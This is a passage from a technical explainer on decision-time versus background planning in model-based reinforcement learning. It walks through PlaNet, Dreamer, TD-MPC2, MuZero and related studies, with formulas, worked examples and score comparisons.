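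Both the deterministic and the random parts of the state matter. In one task, a cart can roll out of the camera's view, so the agent has to remember where it went, which is difficult with a purely random state. With a purely deterministic state, the model can represent only one future, and the search easily exploits the model's errors. In Hafner and colleagues' tests, the agent did not learn at all without the random part.

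### How PlaNet searches for an action

PlaNet has no stored policy or value function. It chooses actions by the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in 1997 for simulations of rare events. The method starts with random guesses and repeatedly narrows them toward the best ones. At each decision, PlaNet does the following:

1. It sets up a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1 for each of the next 12 actions. If an action consists of several numbers, such as the forces on different joints, each number gets its own curve.
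2. It draws 1,000 sequences of 12 actions from these distributions.
3. It runs each sequence through the model from the current latent state and adds up the predicted rewards.
4. It keeps the 100 sequences with the highest totals and fits the distributions to them.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has done 10 rounds.
6. It carries out the mean of the distribution for the first action and drops the other 11.

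After receiving the next image, PlaNet resets the distributions to mean 0 and variance 1 and searches again. Hafner and colleagues chose to start afresh instead of from the previous plan so that the search would not get stuck near an old solution. PlaNet therefore matches decision-time planning on all four features in Sutton and Barto's definition. Each choice takes 10 × 1,000 × 12 = 120,000 predicted steps.

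The repeated narrowing justified the computation it required. A version that took the best of 1,000 random sequences did worse on all six test tasks, which came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies to balance, swing or walk. Scores range from 0 to 1,000. PlaNet averaged 816 over the six tasks after 1,000 episodes of practice. The same search averaged 880 with the exact simulator in place of the learned model, so errors in the model lowered PlaNet's score fairly little.

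The search ignores rewards 13 or more steps away, though, and extending it does not necessarily help. In a test on a running task with the exact simulator, 6 steps were too few and about 8 were best. Much longer horizons hurt because there were more possible sequences to search. Hafner and colleagues, who ran the test, suggested learning a value function to estimate the rewards beyond the horizon.

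### How Dreamer learns from imagined trajectories

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dreamer, which keeps PlaNet's world model and adds two networks, an actor (the policy) and a critic (the value function). Both learn from imagined trajectories, which are sequences of latent states, actions and rewards that the model generates.

Each training step works as follows:

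1. Dreamer draws 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps and computes their latent states, which gives 2,500 starting points.
2. From each starting point, the actor chooses actions and the model predicts the results for 15 steps.
3. Dreamer computes a value target for every imagined state.
4. It adjusts the actor so that its actions lead to higher targets, and the critic so that its estimates move closer to them.

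The targets combine predicted rewards with the critic's own estimates. They can be written as

Vₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λVₜ₊₁]

where v is the critic's estimate, s now stands for the whole latent state, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. At the end of the trajectory, the critic's estimate takes the place of the missing Vₜ₊₁. With λ = 0, the target looks only one step ahead, as in Q-learning. With λ = 1, it uses every imagined reward and consults the critic only at the end. Dreamer uses λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99. For a state at the start of a trajectory, this gives about half the weight (0.95¹⁴, or 0.49) to the estimate that looks the full 15 steps ahead.

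Dreamer also improves its actions differently from PlaNet, which tries out sequences of actions and compares their total predicted rewards. Dreamer's actor, model and critic are all neural networks, so the program can calculate how a small change in an early action would affect later rewards and values, and adjust the actor accordingly.

When Dreamer acts, it updates its latent state from the new image and runs the actor once, without simulating anything. It trains its actor and value networks on imagined trajectories that start from past states instead of the current one. This is background planning, as in Dyna, but with neural networks instead of tables and simulated sequences of 15 steps instead of single steps.

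### Scores, computing time and what else changed

Hafner and colleagues compared the two agents on 20 control tasks after 5 million steps in each environment. Dreamer's average score was 823 and PlaNet's was 333. D4PG, the best model-free agent, averaged 786 but needed 100 million steps. On one GPU, training took about 3 hours per million steps for Dreamer and 11 for PlaNet.

The difference in computing time comes largely from when each agent plans. Both agents repeat each action for two steps, so a 1,000-step episode contains 500 decisions. With the settings above, PlaNet's searches use 60 million predicted steps per episode. Dreamer makes 100 training updates for each episode it collects, using 100 × 2,500 × 15, or 3.75 million, imagined steps. Each of Dreamer's steps takes more computation because the actor must also be adjusted, but there are only a sixteenth as many. After training,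 Dreamer needs no imagined steps, while PlaNet still needs 60 million predicted steps per episode.

The difference in scores is harder to interpret. In its original tests, PlaNet repeated each action between two and eight times, depending on the task. For the comparison with Dreamer, Hafner and colleagues ran it again with two repeats everywhere, to avoid tuning this setting for each of the 20 tasks. On the six tasks that appear in both papers, PlaNet did much worse the second time:

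| Task | PlaNet, original test | PlaNet, run again | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 821 | 313 | 834 |
| Reacher (easy) | 832 | 469 | 935 |
| Cheetah run | 662 | 496 | 895 |
| Finger spin | 700 | 495 | 499 |
| Cup catch | 930 | 456 | 962 |
| Walker walk | 951 | 945 | 962 |
| Average | 816 | 529 | 848 |

Dreamer's average lead is 319 points over PlaNet's second run but only 32 over its original test, in which PlaNet had about a fifth as much experience. Repeating each action fewer times reduces how far ahead PlaNet plans. In cartpole swing-up, where the agent has to swing a pole upright by moving a cart, 12 actions cover 96 steps when each is repeated eight times, but only 24 when each is repeated twice. This can't fully explain PlaNet's lower scores, because the finger task used two repeats both times and its score still fell by 205 points. Dreamer did well with one setting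 for all tasks, which is a practical advantage.

Unlike PlaNet, Dreamer also had a critic. The most informative test is a version of Dreamer without one, whose actor learns only from the rewards within the imagined trajectory. That actor and PlaNet's search maximize nearly the same objective, one during training and the other at each decision. Both were shortsighted and succeeded mainly on tasks such as walking, where good actions are rewarded quickly. With its critic, Dreamer beat both on 16 of the 20 tasks and tied on the other four. Its largest gains over PlaNet came on tasks where PlaNet scored almost nothing, such as swinging up a pendulum (833 against 3).

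Most of the improvement in scores therefore probably comes from the critic. To test the timing of planning directly, the comparison would also have needed a version of PlaNet that added the critic's estimate to the end of each searched sequence.

### From Atari to Minecraft

The later Dreamer agents still planned during training and acted with the policy alone. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, replaced the bell-curve samples in the latent state with samples from discrete categories. Their agent, DreamerV2, was the first to reach human-level performance on a benchmark of 55 Atari games by learning its behaviour entirely inside a separately trained world model. It trained on a single GPU and outperformed Rainbow and IQN, the best single-GPU model-free agents.

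DreamerV2 also helps to separate two of the changes between PlaNet and Dreamer: the move to background planning and the use of gradients calculated through the model. On Atari, these gradients worked substantially worse than a simpler rule that makes an imagined action more likely if it led to a better result than the critic expected. Background planning with a neural world model can therefore succeed without the gradients that the first Dreamer relied on, although they worked better than the simpler rule on continuous control tasks, such as moving robot joints.

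*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) introduced DreamerV3, which was meant to work without tuning. It used a single configuration for more than 150 tasks and beat specialized methods on most of the benchmarks. It did this partly by compressing large numbers before predicting them, so that games with very different scoring systems could share the same settings. The critic now also learned from recorded trajectories, at 0.3 times the weight of imagined ones.

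DreamerV3 was also the first agent to learn to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations or a sequence of easier training tasks. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find one. The agent received rewards for 12 items along the way, and a change to the controls made breaking blocks easier. It still imagined only 16 steps ahead, so the actor could learn about later rewards only through the critic's estimates. DreamerV3 raised γ from the original 0.99 to 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its value instead of 0.004%.

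Every DreamerV3 agent trained on Minecraft found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, using one GPU for nine days. However, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) describes DreamerV3 as solving the task only occasionally and suggests that DreamerV3's recurrent model may not remember enough. EfficientZero, which searches at decision time, still had the best results on a version of the Atari benchmark limited to two hours of play. Hafner and colleagues point out that EfficientZero also differed from DreamerV3 in other ways, such as restarting levels early.

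Dreamer 4 moves all of the planning to before the agent's first real action. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, replaced the RSSM with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and gave the agent 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Training has three phases:

1. The world model learns to predict the recorded video from the players' actions.
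2. The agent learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards.
3. The policy improves through reinforcement learning on imagined play, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitated behaviour.

The agent never practises in the real game. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, following a fixed list of subtasks, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and obtained diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on the vision-language model Gemma 3, which only imitated the recordings, made the pickaxe in 11%. Comparing Dreamer 4 before and after the third phase is a better test of the value of planning, since the world model stays the same. Imagined practice raised success rates and made the agent reach its milestones faster, with the largest improvements on the hardest items.

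The size of the new model also favours background planning. Dreamer 4's model generates 21 frames per second on one powerful GPU. At that speed, a search with PlaNet's 120,000 predicted steps would take about an hour and a half per decision if the steps ran one after another, and the agent must make 20 decisions per second in the game. Running many sequences at once would cut the time, but not nearly enough for that GPU to keep up.

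The older design remains in use. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, a July 2026 paper, treats DreamerV3 as a representative example of reinforcement learning with a latent world model.

### TD-MPC2 and searches that start from a policy

TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), designed for continuous control, combines a learned policy and value function with a new search at every decision. Its model also predicts in a latent space but has no decoder, so it learns only what helps to predict future latent states, rewards and values.

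Its search resembles PlaNet's, with three changes. TD-MPC2 draws some of the candidate sequences from its policy, so the search begins with some sensible options. It starts from the previous solution, moved forward by one step, where PlaNet starts afresh. And it adds a value estimate to the end of each sequence, giving the score

R(z₀,a₀) + γR(z₁,a₁) + … + γᴴ⁻¹R(zH₋₁,aH₋₁) + γᴴQ(zH,aH)

where z is the latent state, R the predicted reward, H the horizon and Q the learned value. The last term supplies the estimate of later rewards that PlaNet lacked.

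TD-MPC2 is a blend closer to Dyna-2 than to PlaNet and Dreamer combined. Dyna-2 combined lasting knowledge from real experience with a search from the current state. TD-MPC2's policy and values learn from recorded actions and real rewards, with some help from latent states the model predicts, whereas Dreamer's actor chooses new actions inside the model and learns from their predicted results.

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 tasks with one set of settings, and it outperformed DreamerV3 in all four groups of tasks. The gap was especially large for a simulated dog with 38 controls, where DreamerV3 sometimes became numerically unstable, and for picking up and stacking objects. But the two performed about equally on ten tasks with camera images. The agents also differ in their models and training, so these results don't isolate the effect of searching before each action. TD-MPC2 could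 not handle discrete actions such as button presses, which DreamerV3 was already known to handle well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists reliability in deployment as an open problem.

*MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent blend that gives a cleaner estimate of what search adds to a policy. It trained a policy and a world model for teams of agents on recorded data, then froze both. The team can either carry out the policy's first suggestion or have the policy generate eight sequences, use the world model to score them, and start the best one before planning again. Search improved the average result in 26 of 30 settings, with a mean relative gain of 22%, although one unusually large gain raises that figure. Generating and scoring the sequences took about half a second per decision,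 of which scoring took 12.1 milliseconds, or 2.5%.

### Imagination, online planning and other names

Hafner and colleagues call PlaNet's search "online planning" and Dreamer's training "latent imagination". They do not describe these methods as "decision-time planning" or "background planning". They also do not use "amortized planning", another name for planning during training and reusing the results in later decisions.

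The Dreamer papers vary in how they use the word "planning". The DreamerV2 paper calls the length of its imagined trajectories the "planning horizon", which agrees with Sutton and Barto's broad meaning. The DreamerV3 paper uses a narrower term and says that the agent acts "without lookahead planning". The introduction to Dreamer 4 lists planning and reinforcement learning in imagination as alternatives, whereas Sutton and Barto would count both as planning. Hansen and colleagues go further and describe DreamerV3 as training a "model-free policy" with a learned model, which is accurate if "model-free" refers only to how the policy chooses an action.

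*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* uses the textbook's terms. The thesis defines background planning as planning that does not immediately improve the agent's next decision, which fits all four Dreamer agents. Surveys of world models tend to use other names. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) separate "imagination-based planning" from "latent policy learning". This is roughly the same division, though "imagination" here refers to planning instead of policy training. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite Dyna, Dreamer and MuZero together as agents that learn "to imagine futures before acting". This describes MuZero's search well, but Dreamer imagines futures during training, mostly from situations it has already left.

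## MuZero, where search both chooses the move and trains the network

MuZero searches before every move, as PlaNet does, and also uses its model to improve a stored policy, as Dreamer does. It improves the policy by training the network to imitate the results of the search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, showed that one algorithm could learn both board games and video games this way without knowing their rules in advance.

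### AlphaZero, which knew the rules

MuZero grew out of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from random play and the rules of the game. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result. Its Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses p to direct simulations toward promising moves and v to score each new position, so it doesn't have to play simulated games to the end.

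After a search, AlphaZero counts how often it tried each move from the current position. The share of visits that each move received, π, determines which move it plays. When the game is over, it trains the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). A small penalty on large weights is left out here. The first term pulls the estimate toward the actual result, and the second pulls the move probabilities toward the visit shares.

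The visit shares are usually better than the network's own probabilities, because the search has examined what follows each move. Once the network has learned to imitate them, the next search starts from better probabilities. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) calls this loop by its usual name, expert iteration, where the "expert" is the search. The trained network made AlphaZero's search very selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, but lost none of their 100 games.

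### Three learned functions

AlphaZero needs the rules to work out which position follows each simulated move. MuZero replaces them with a learned model made up of three functions:

- The **representation function**, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. In Atari, the input is the last 32 screen images and the actions that led to them.
- The **dynamics function**, rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a hidden state and an imagined action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
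- The **prediction function**, pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ), gives the move probabilities and value for a hidden state, like AlphaZero's network.

The superscript k counts imagined moves ahead of the current position.

MuZero's hidden states only have to support accurate predictions of rewards, values and move probabilities, whereas PlaNet and Dreamer learn to reconstruct images. MuZero's hidden states can therefore leave out details such as scenery that never affects the score. MuZero receives a list of the legal moves in the real position, but not for positions inside the search tree. The network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games.

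### How the search chooses what to try

Inside the tree, MuZero's search picks the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

As in UCT, Q(s,a) is the move's average result and N(s) and N(s,a) are visit counts, but MuZero rescales Q(s,a) to lie between 0 and 1. The new term, P(s,a), is the network's probability for the move, and it helps decide where to explore. The factor c equals 1.25 + log[(N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652], which stays close to 1.25 in searches of the size MuZero uses.

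Suppose an agent in a video game can move left, move right or fire, and has run 25 simulations from its current position:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits so far | Average result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Right | 0.3 | 14 | 0.7 | 0.83 |
| Fire | 0.2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.72 |

The next simulation goes right. The network initially scored left higher, but the results have been better for right, and the bonus for left shrinks with each visit.

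When a simulation reaches an untried move, MuZero runs the dynamics and prediction functions once, adds the new hidden state to the tree, and uses the predicted rewards and value to update the averages along the path. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, which has fewer possible actions. For each board game, 1,000 specialized chips ran the searches that played the training games, while 16 trained the network.

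### What the network learns from

To train the model, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game and computes its hidden state. It then runs the dynamics function for five steps, using the actions that the agent really took. At each step it compares three predictions with three targets:

- The target for the reward is the reward the agent actually received.
- The target for the move probabilities is the visit shares from the search at that point in the game.
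- The target for the value is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the sum of the next ten discounted rewards plus the discounted value that the search estimated for the position after them.

In Atari games, MuZero's training uses search results in both the target move probabilities and the last term of the value target. The dynamics function learns indirectly, since no training target specifies what its hidden states should contain.

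MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Over 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of the human testers' level. The best earlier agent, the model-free R2D2, reached 1,921% after almost twice as many frames of play. But MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very hard to find.

### One position, three uses

If the averages in the example stay about the same, the 50 simulations end with 15 visits for left, 32 for right and 3 for fire. MuZero first uses this search to choose an action, which is decision-time planning. Early in training, it picks each move in proportion to its visits, so it goes right with probability 64%. Late in training, it raises the counts to the fourth power before picking, so the probability of going right is about 95%.

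The program uses the search results a second time when it draws this position from its records for training. The visit shares of 0.30, 0.64 and 0.06 are now the target for the network, which had given 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The policy part of the loss is 1.08, and it would fall to 0.82 if the network reproduced the shares exactly. Training changes weights that the network uses in every position, so the agent will also be more likely to go right in similar ones. MuZero therefore stores what it learns from search in the network's weights, whereas an ordinary chess program would have discarded the search and Dyna-2 kept its search results in a separate, transient memory.

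For the third use, suppose the game ended long ago and the network has since learned that firing here leads to more reward later. The program takes the stored screens, computes a new hidden state with the current network and runs another 50 simulations. This time left gets 5 visits, right 10 and fire 35, so the new target is 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. The agent does not act on this result because that game is over. Schrittwieser and colleagues called this variant MuZero Reanalyze (later spelled Reanalyse) and used fresh targets in 80% of updates.

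Reanalyse is background planning in almost every respect. It works on stored positions instead of the current one, and its only output is a better policy for later use. Dyna also returns to states the agent has visited, but it makes a one-step update at each one, whereas Reanalyse runs a complete tree search.

The procedure is the same MCTS that chooses moves during play. Whether a search counts as background or decision-time planning therefore depends on where the program runs it and how it uses the result, and MCTS is a decision-time method only in its usual application.

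Reanalyse goes further than experience replay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that it reuses the stored observations and actions but updates their targets.

Researchers have classified MuZero differently depending on which use of search they had in mind. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* cites it as an example of an agent that plans at decision time. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) applies that label only to the trained agent, whose network no longer changes. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) adopts Sutton and Barto's two terms and places MuZero in a family of methods that combine both kinds of planning.

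### Switching the search off

Hamrick and colleagues, also at DeepMind, studied which use of search made MuZero successful. They separated three uses: computing targets for the policy, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions at test time. They had the agent sample its moves directly from the policy when search was switched off for acting, and limited lookahead to one step when it was switched off for computing targets.

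They tested five versions on eight tasks, with ten training runs for each. A score of 0 means the level of an untrained network and 100 that of full MuZero:

| Version | Search for targets | Search for acting in training | Search at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step | No | No | 46.7 |
| Learn | Full | No | No | 68.5 |
| Data | One step | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Full | Yes | No | 90.3 |
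| Full MuZero | Full | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Better targets alone raised the median by about 22 points, and better actions during training alone raised it by 20. Using both raised it by almost 44, roughly the sum of the two. Searching at test time added only the last 10 points.

Acting with search meant choosing one action at a time, like any decision-time planner, but the 20-point gain from it appeared later, in an agent that had stopped searching. Better actions led the agent to more useful states, and the policy learned from them. Decision-time planning can therefore supply the good experience that background planning needs.

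The Learn version searched from each state the agent reached, as a decision-time planner would, but used the result only for training, not for choosing the action. This makes it background planning with unusual timing. Hamrick and colleagues compare it to modern Dyna-style methods.

The medians hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Learn | Data | Learn+Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
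| Cheetah (running) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Hero (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman (a simplified Pacman) | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Go on a 9-by-9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |

Search at test time mattered most in Acrobot and Go. The Go agent won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, with search and 40% without it. In Acrobot, rewards are rare, and an agent that did not search during training never found rewards it could learn from. In Sokoban, by contrast, where mistakes can be permanent, good actions during training did not help unless the agent also had full search targets to learn from.

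Some of the gains over the One-Step version may come from differences in model training rather than from search. The One-Step version trained its model to predict only one step ahead, while the other four versions trained theirs to predict five. Comparisons among those four don't have this problem.

### Shallow searches and unfamiliar mazes

Hamrick and colleagues next varied the search used in training, then tested the resulting policy without search. Limiting the tree to a few steps made little difference in most tasks. Deeper trees helped in Go and Sokoban, though a depth of two still gave reasonable results, and deep trees hurt performance in Minipacman. Carefully balancing exploration beyond the first move mattered only in Go.

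The number of simulations had a stronger effect. More simulations generally produced a better policy, but too many made it worse in several tasks, and very few were enough in Ms. Pacman. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that MuZero could learn Ms. Pacman with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions.

After training, full MuZero scored only about 7 percentage points higher with search than without it on the seven tasks other than Go. Raising the number of simulations to 625 lowered the median score by almost 5 points, probably because errors in the model add up in long searches. Go was again the exception, since in the original MuZero experiments MuZero's Go play kept improving with searches up to 100 times as long as those in training, whereas its Atari scores levelled off at about 100 simulations.

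Hamrick and colleagues tested generalization by training agents on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and then giving them new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Search with the exact game simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but the agents still did much worse than one trained directly on the new mazes.

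The model was therefore only part of the problem. MuZero's search uses the policy to choose branches and the value function to score them, and both had learned from only a few mazes. An experiment with breadth-first search, which tries all moves without using the policy, supports this explanation. Performance collapsed even with the exact simulator, apparently because the value function was unreliable for moves the policy would rarely make. Even an accurate model is not enough for decision-time planning to adapt quickly if the search relies on poor stored estimates.

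The study covers only agents that each learned a single task, in environments that were mostly deterministic and fully visible. It measures performance after a large, fixed amount of training, so it doesn't show how much search helps when experience is scarce. It also leaves out Reanalyse. Hamrick and colleagues suspected that many popular test environments require little reasoning, which would make deep search look less useful than it is.

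The policy that performed nearly as well without search at test time had been trained to imitate search. Its performance shows that a network can learn much of what planning finds, but provides little evidence about how a policy trained without search would perform.

### Learning from recordings alone

In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021), Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues studied part of what Hamrick's group had left out. They varied the share of training targets that came from Reanalyse while keeping the number of searches and network updates constant. With 99.5% reanalysed targets, MuZero reached a median of 127% of human level in Atari from 20 million frames. Their largest run used a hundred times as many frames and reached 1,332%.

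At 100%, the agent never plays during training and learns only from recordings. They called this version MuZero Unplugged. In this setting all the planning during training is background planning, so a comparison can separate it neatly from search during play. The table gives median normalized scores over 46 Atari games, with 0 for random play:

| How the policy learned | Acting from the policy | Acting with search |
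|---|---|---|
| Imitating all recorded actions | 54.0 | 169.7 |
| Imitating recorded actions that the value function favours | 155.6 | 172.5 |
| Imitating search results (Reanalyse) | 203.2 | 265.3 |

Training on search targets produced the best policy. Searching during play improved every policy, adding 62 points even to the one trained on search targets. That is a larger share than in Hamrick's study, perhaps because an agent that cannot test its own actions has more mistakes left for search to correct.

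These searches don't have to be deep. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) replaced the tree search in training with a single step through the learned model. On the same Atari benchmark, it outperformed MuZero Unplugged by 43% and reached a score of 150% in 1 hour, compared with 17.8 hours for MuZero Unplugged.

### Recent work on search in training and in play

Some researchers have since removed search from training altogether. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, built KLENT, a model-free agent that learns board games by self-play. Its network directly estimates the value Q of each move, and the target for its policy π is

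π′(a) ∝ exp[(Q(a) + β log π(a)) / (α + β)]

where β limits how far the new policy moves from the old one and α keeps it from becoming too predictable. This formula takes over the role of the visit shares. In tests on five games, including 9-by-9 Go, Hex and Othello, KLENT learned up to four times as efficiently as existing methods.

This fits Hamrick's finding that shallow targets are often good enough, and extends it to board games, where search had seemed most necessary. But training the policy with less computation doesn't remove the benefit of search during play, which accounted for almost half of the score of Hamrick's Go agent.

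Even search during play may be unnecessary in Sokoban. According to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, agents with no explicit model outperform MuZero in this game, although the paper also finds that such an agent plans internally.

*When Search Teaches Style* (2025) examines what an AlphaZero agent retains from training with search once the search is removed. It changes only the move probabilities at the root of the search during training, then compares the trained agents with and without search. Most tests of AlphaZero-type agents keep the search on, which makes it hard to tell whether the network has learned a habit or the search produces it each time.

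Other researchers have applied MuZero's loop to robot control. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) starts from TD-MPC2, whose policy guides the search, and adds the step TD-MPC2 lacks by training the policy to imitate the search. Replanning every stored example at each update would take too much computation, so the method reuses old search results as targets and refreshes them gradually, a technique called "lazy reanalyze".

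Search during play takes time, and the environment may change before the search finishes. *Finding the Time to Think* has the agent commit to its next few actions while it searches. The search first simulates those actions, then plans from the state where its chosen action will take effect. It produces a single action for a single state, as decision-time planning does, but the agent has not reached that state yet. The method needs an exact simulator, so it works with AlphaZero's kind of model but not with MuZero's.

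## Experiments that compare the two kinds of planning

Hamrick and colleagues switched search on and off inside a single agent. Alver and Precup instead compared decision-time planners with background planners and asked when each does better. They released their paper in June 2022 as *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and later revised and retitled it *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*. In both versions, they conclude that modern decision-time planners can match or beat modern background planners. For the simplest planners, they report in the first version that decision-time planning does worse, but in the second that the two are on par.

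### Both kinds as dynamic programming

Alver and Precup describe each kind of planning by how far it improves a policy. They treat decision-time planning as policy iteration focused on the current state. A plain rollout is a single step of policy iteration. An exhaustive search finds the best action under the model, as policy iteration does if it runs until it converges. Methods such as MCTS fall in between. Alver and Precup treat background planning as value iteration, which applies one-step updates to many states and can also stop early or continue until the values converge.

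Alver and Precup count any algorithm that plans at decision time as a decision-time planner, even if it also trains a stored value function, so MuZero counts as one. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, which takes its terminology from them, classifies MuZero the same way.

### Why background planning won in the first version

The June 2022 paper's simplest decision-time planner uses Tesauro and Galperin's rollouts with a learned model and a fixed, randomly chosen base policy. Its simplest background planner is a version of Dyna-Q that keeps updating its values after each episode until they converge. Both planners store everything in tables.

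The rollout planner improves its base policy once, while Dyna-Q finds an optimal policy for its model. If both use the same model, Dyna-Q's policy does at least as well as the rollout policy in that model. Whether it also does so in the real environment depends on the model's errors. Alver and Precup call a model "performance-resembling" if the two policies rank in the same order in the model and the environment, and "performance-contrasting" if the order is reversed. In the environment, background planning does at least as well as decision-time planning with the first type of model, and decision-time planning does at least as well with the second. The proofs take a few lines because the definitions already specify whether the ranking in the model holds in the environment.

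When each planner learns its own model, the results cover only two extreme cases. The rollout planner does at least as well as Dyna-Q if the optimal policy in Dyna-Q's model is the worst possible one in the environment, and Dyna-Q does at least as well as the rollout planner if that policy is also optimal in the environment. A table-based model becomes exact with enough exploration, so Dyna-Q should eventually do at least as well. None of these guarantees extend to neural networks.

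Alver and Precup checked the results in a small grid world where one move in ten slips, averaging over 100 runs. They first gave both planners ten hand-made models in which the goal moved gradually from a misleading square to the correct one. The rollout planner did better with the first five models and Dyna-Q with the last five. Next, the planners started with a wrong model and corrected it through experience. They already knew how moves worked and had to learn only the rewards. The rollout planner led at first and Dyna-Q overtook it, and the same thing happened after Alver and Precup changed the rewards at episode 25.

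These results depend on how much each planner improves its policy, not on when it plans. Alver and Precup say the results hold for any table-based pair in which the decision-time planner's improvement step is no larger than the background planner's. They left out exhaustive search because it is too slow for tasks that need quick responses. With exhaustive search and the same model, the decision-time planner would also have found an optimal policy for that model, and the difference would have disappeared.

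### What changed in the second version

The later version lets the rollout policy improve over time. The corridor from the first section shows the problem with a fixed rollout policy. Suppose the base policy always moves left and the model is exact. At C, a rollout that starts by moving right enters G and scores 1. At A, a rollout that starts by moving right reaches B, then follows the base policy back to A and stays there, so it scores 0, the same as moving left. More rollouts would not help the planner choose between the two moves at A, whereas Dyna-Q assigns moving right a value of 0.81.

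If the improved choices become the new base policy, rollouts in the next round go right at C, so moving right from B scores 0.9. In the third round, moving right from A scores 0.81, the same as in Dyna-Q.

The later version also assumes value-equivalent models, which lead to the right values even if other details are wrong. With such models and an improving policy, both planners approach the same optimum. The June paper already contained evidence for this. In one experiment, Alver and Precup gave the table-based decision-time planner a continually improving value function, and the gap between it and background planning gradually closed once both models were good enough.

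The earlier conclusion therefore applies largely to rollouts with a fixed policy. However, the new comparison separates the two kinds of planning less cleanly, because an agent has to store an improving policy between moves. This gives its decision-time planner some of the lasting memory that distinguishes background planning in the textbook.

### Modern planners in familiar and unfamiliar mazes

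For the modern comparison, Alver and Precup used two neural-network agents from earlier work by Mingde Zhao and colleagues. The decision-time agent searches from its current state and scores the end points of the search with a stored value function, which it trains only on real transitions. The background agent acts directly on its stored values and can train them on real transitions, simulated ones or both. Alver and Precup chose the decision-time agent to represent systems like MuZero and the background agent to represent systems like DreamerV2.

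Each agent ran 50 times in four small mazes, earning a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The decision-time agent did slightly worse when it searched for 15 steps instead of 1 or 5, because errors in its model added up. The background agent's model predicted only one step at a time, so its errors could not add up in this way, but simulated transitions still slowed the agent's learning. When the agent trained only on simulated transitions, it sometimes failed to reach near-optimal performance, especially in the two mazes that were harder to model.

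This test may make background planning look weaker than it is in practice. DreamerV2 and similar agents train their model for a while before they learn from its predictions. Alver and Precup acknowledge that this initial training could reduce or even prevent the harm, but they left it out because the decision-time agent had no equivalent.

In two tests of transfer, the agents trained on randomly generated grids with lava and then faced transposed grids, with rows and columns swapped. In the first test, the agents could keep learning after the change. The background agent adapted more slowly because its model kept generating transitions like those in the old grids. In the second, the agents could not train on the transposed grids. The decision-time agent did significantly better at every density of lava because it could search the new grid, while the background agent had only its stored values.

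Such an advantage is not guaranteed. Search with a learned model barely helped Hamrick's agents in unfamiliar Minipacman mazes.

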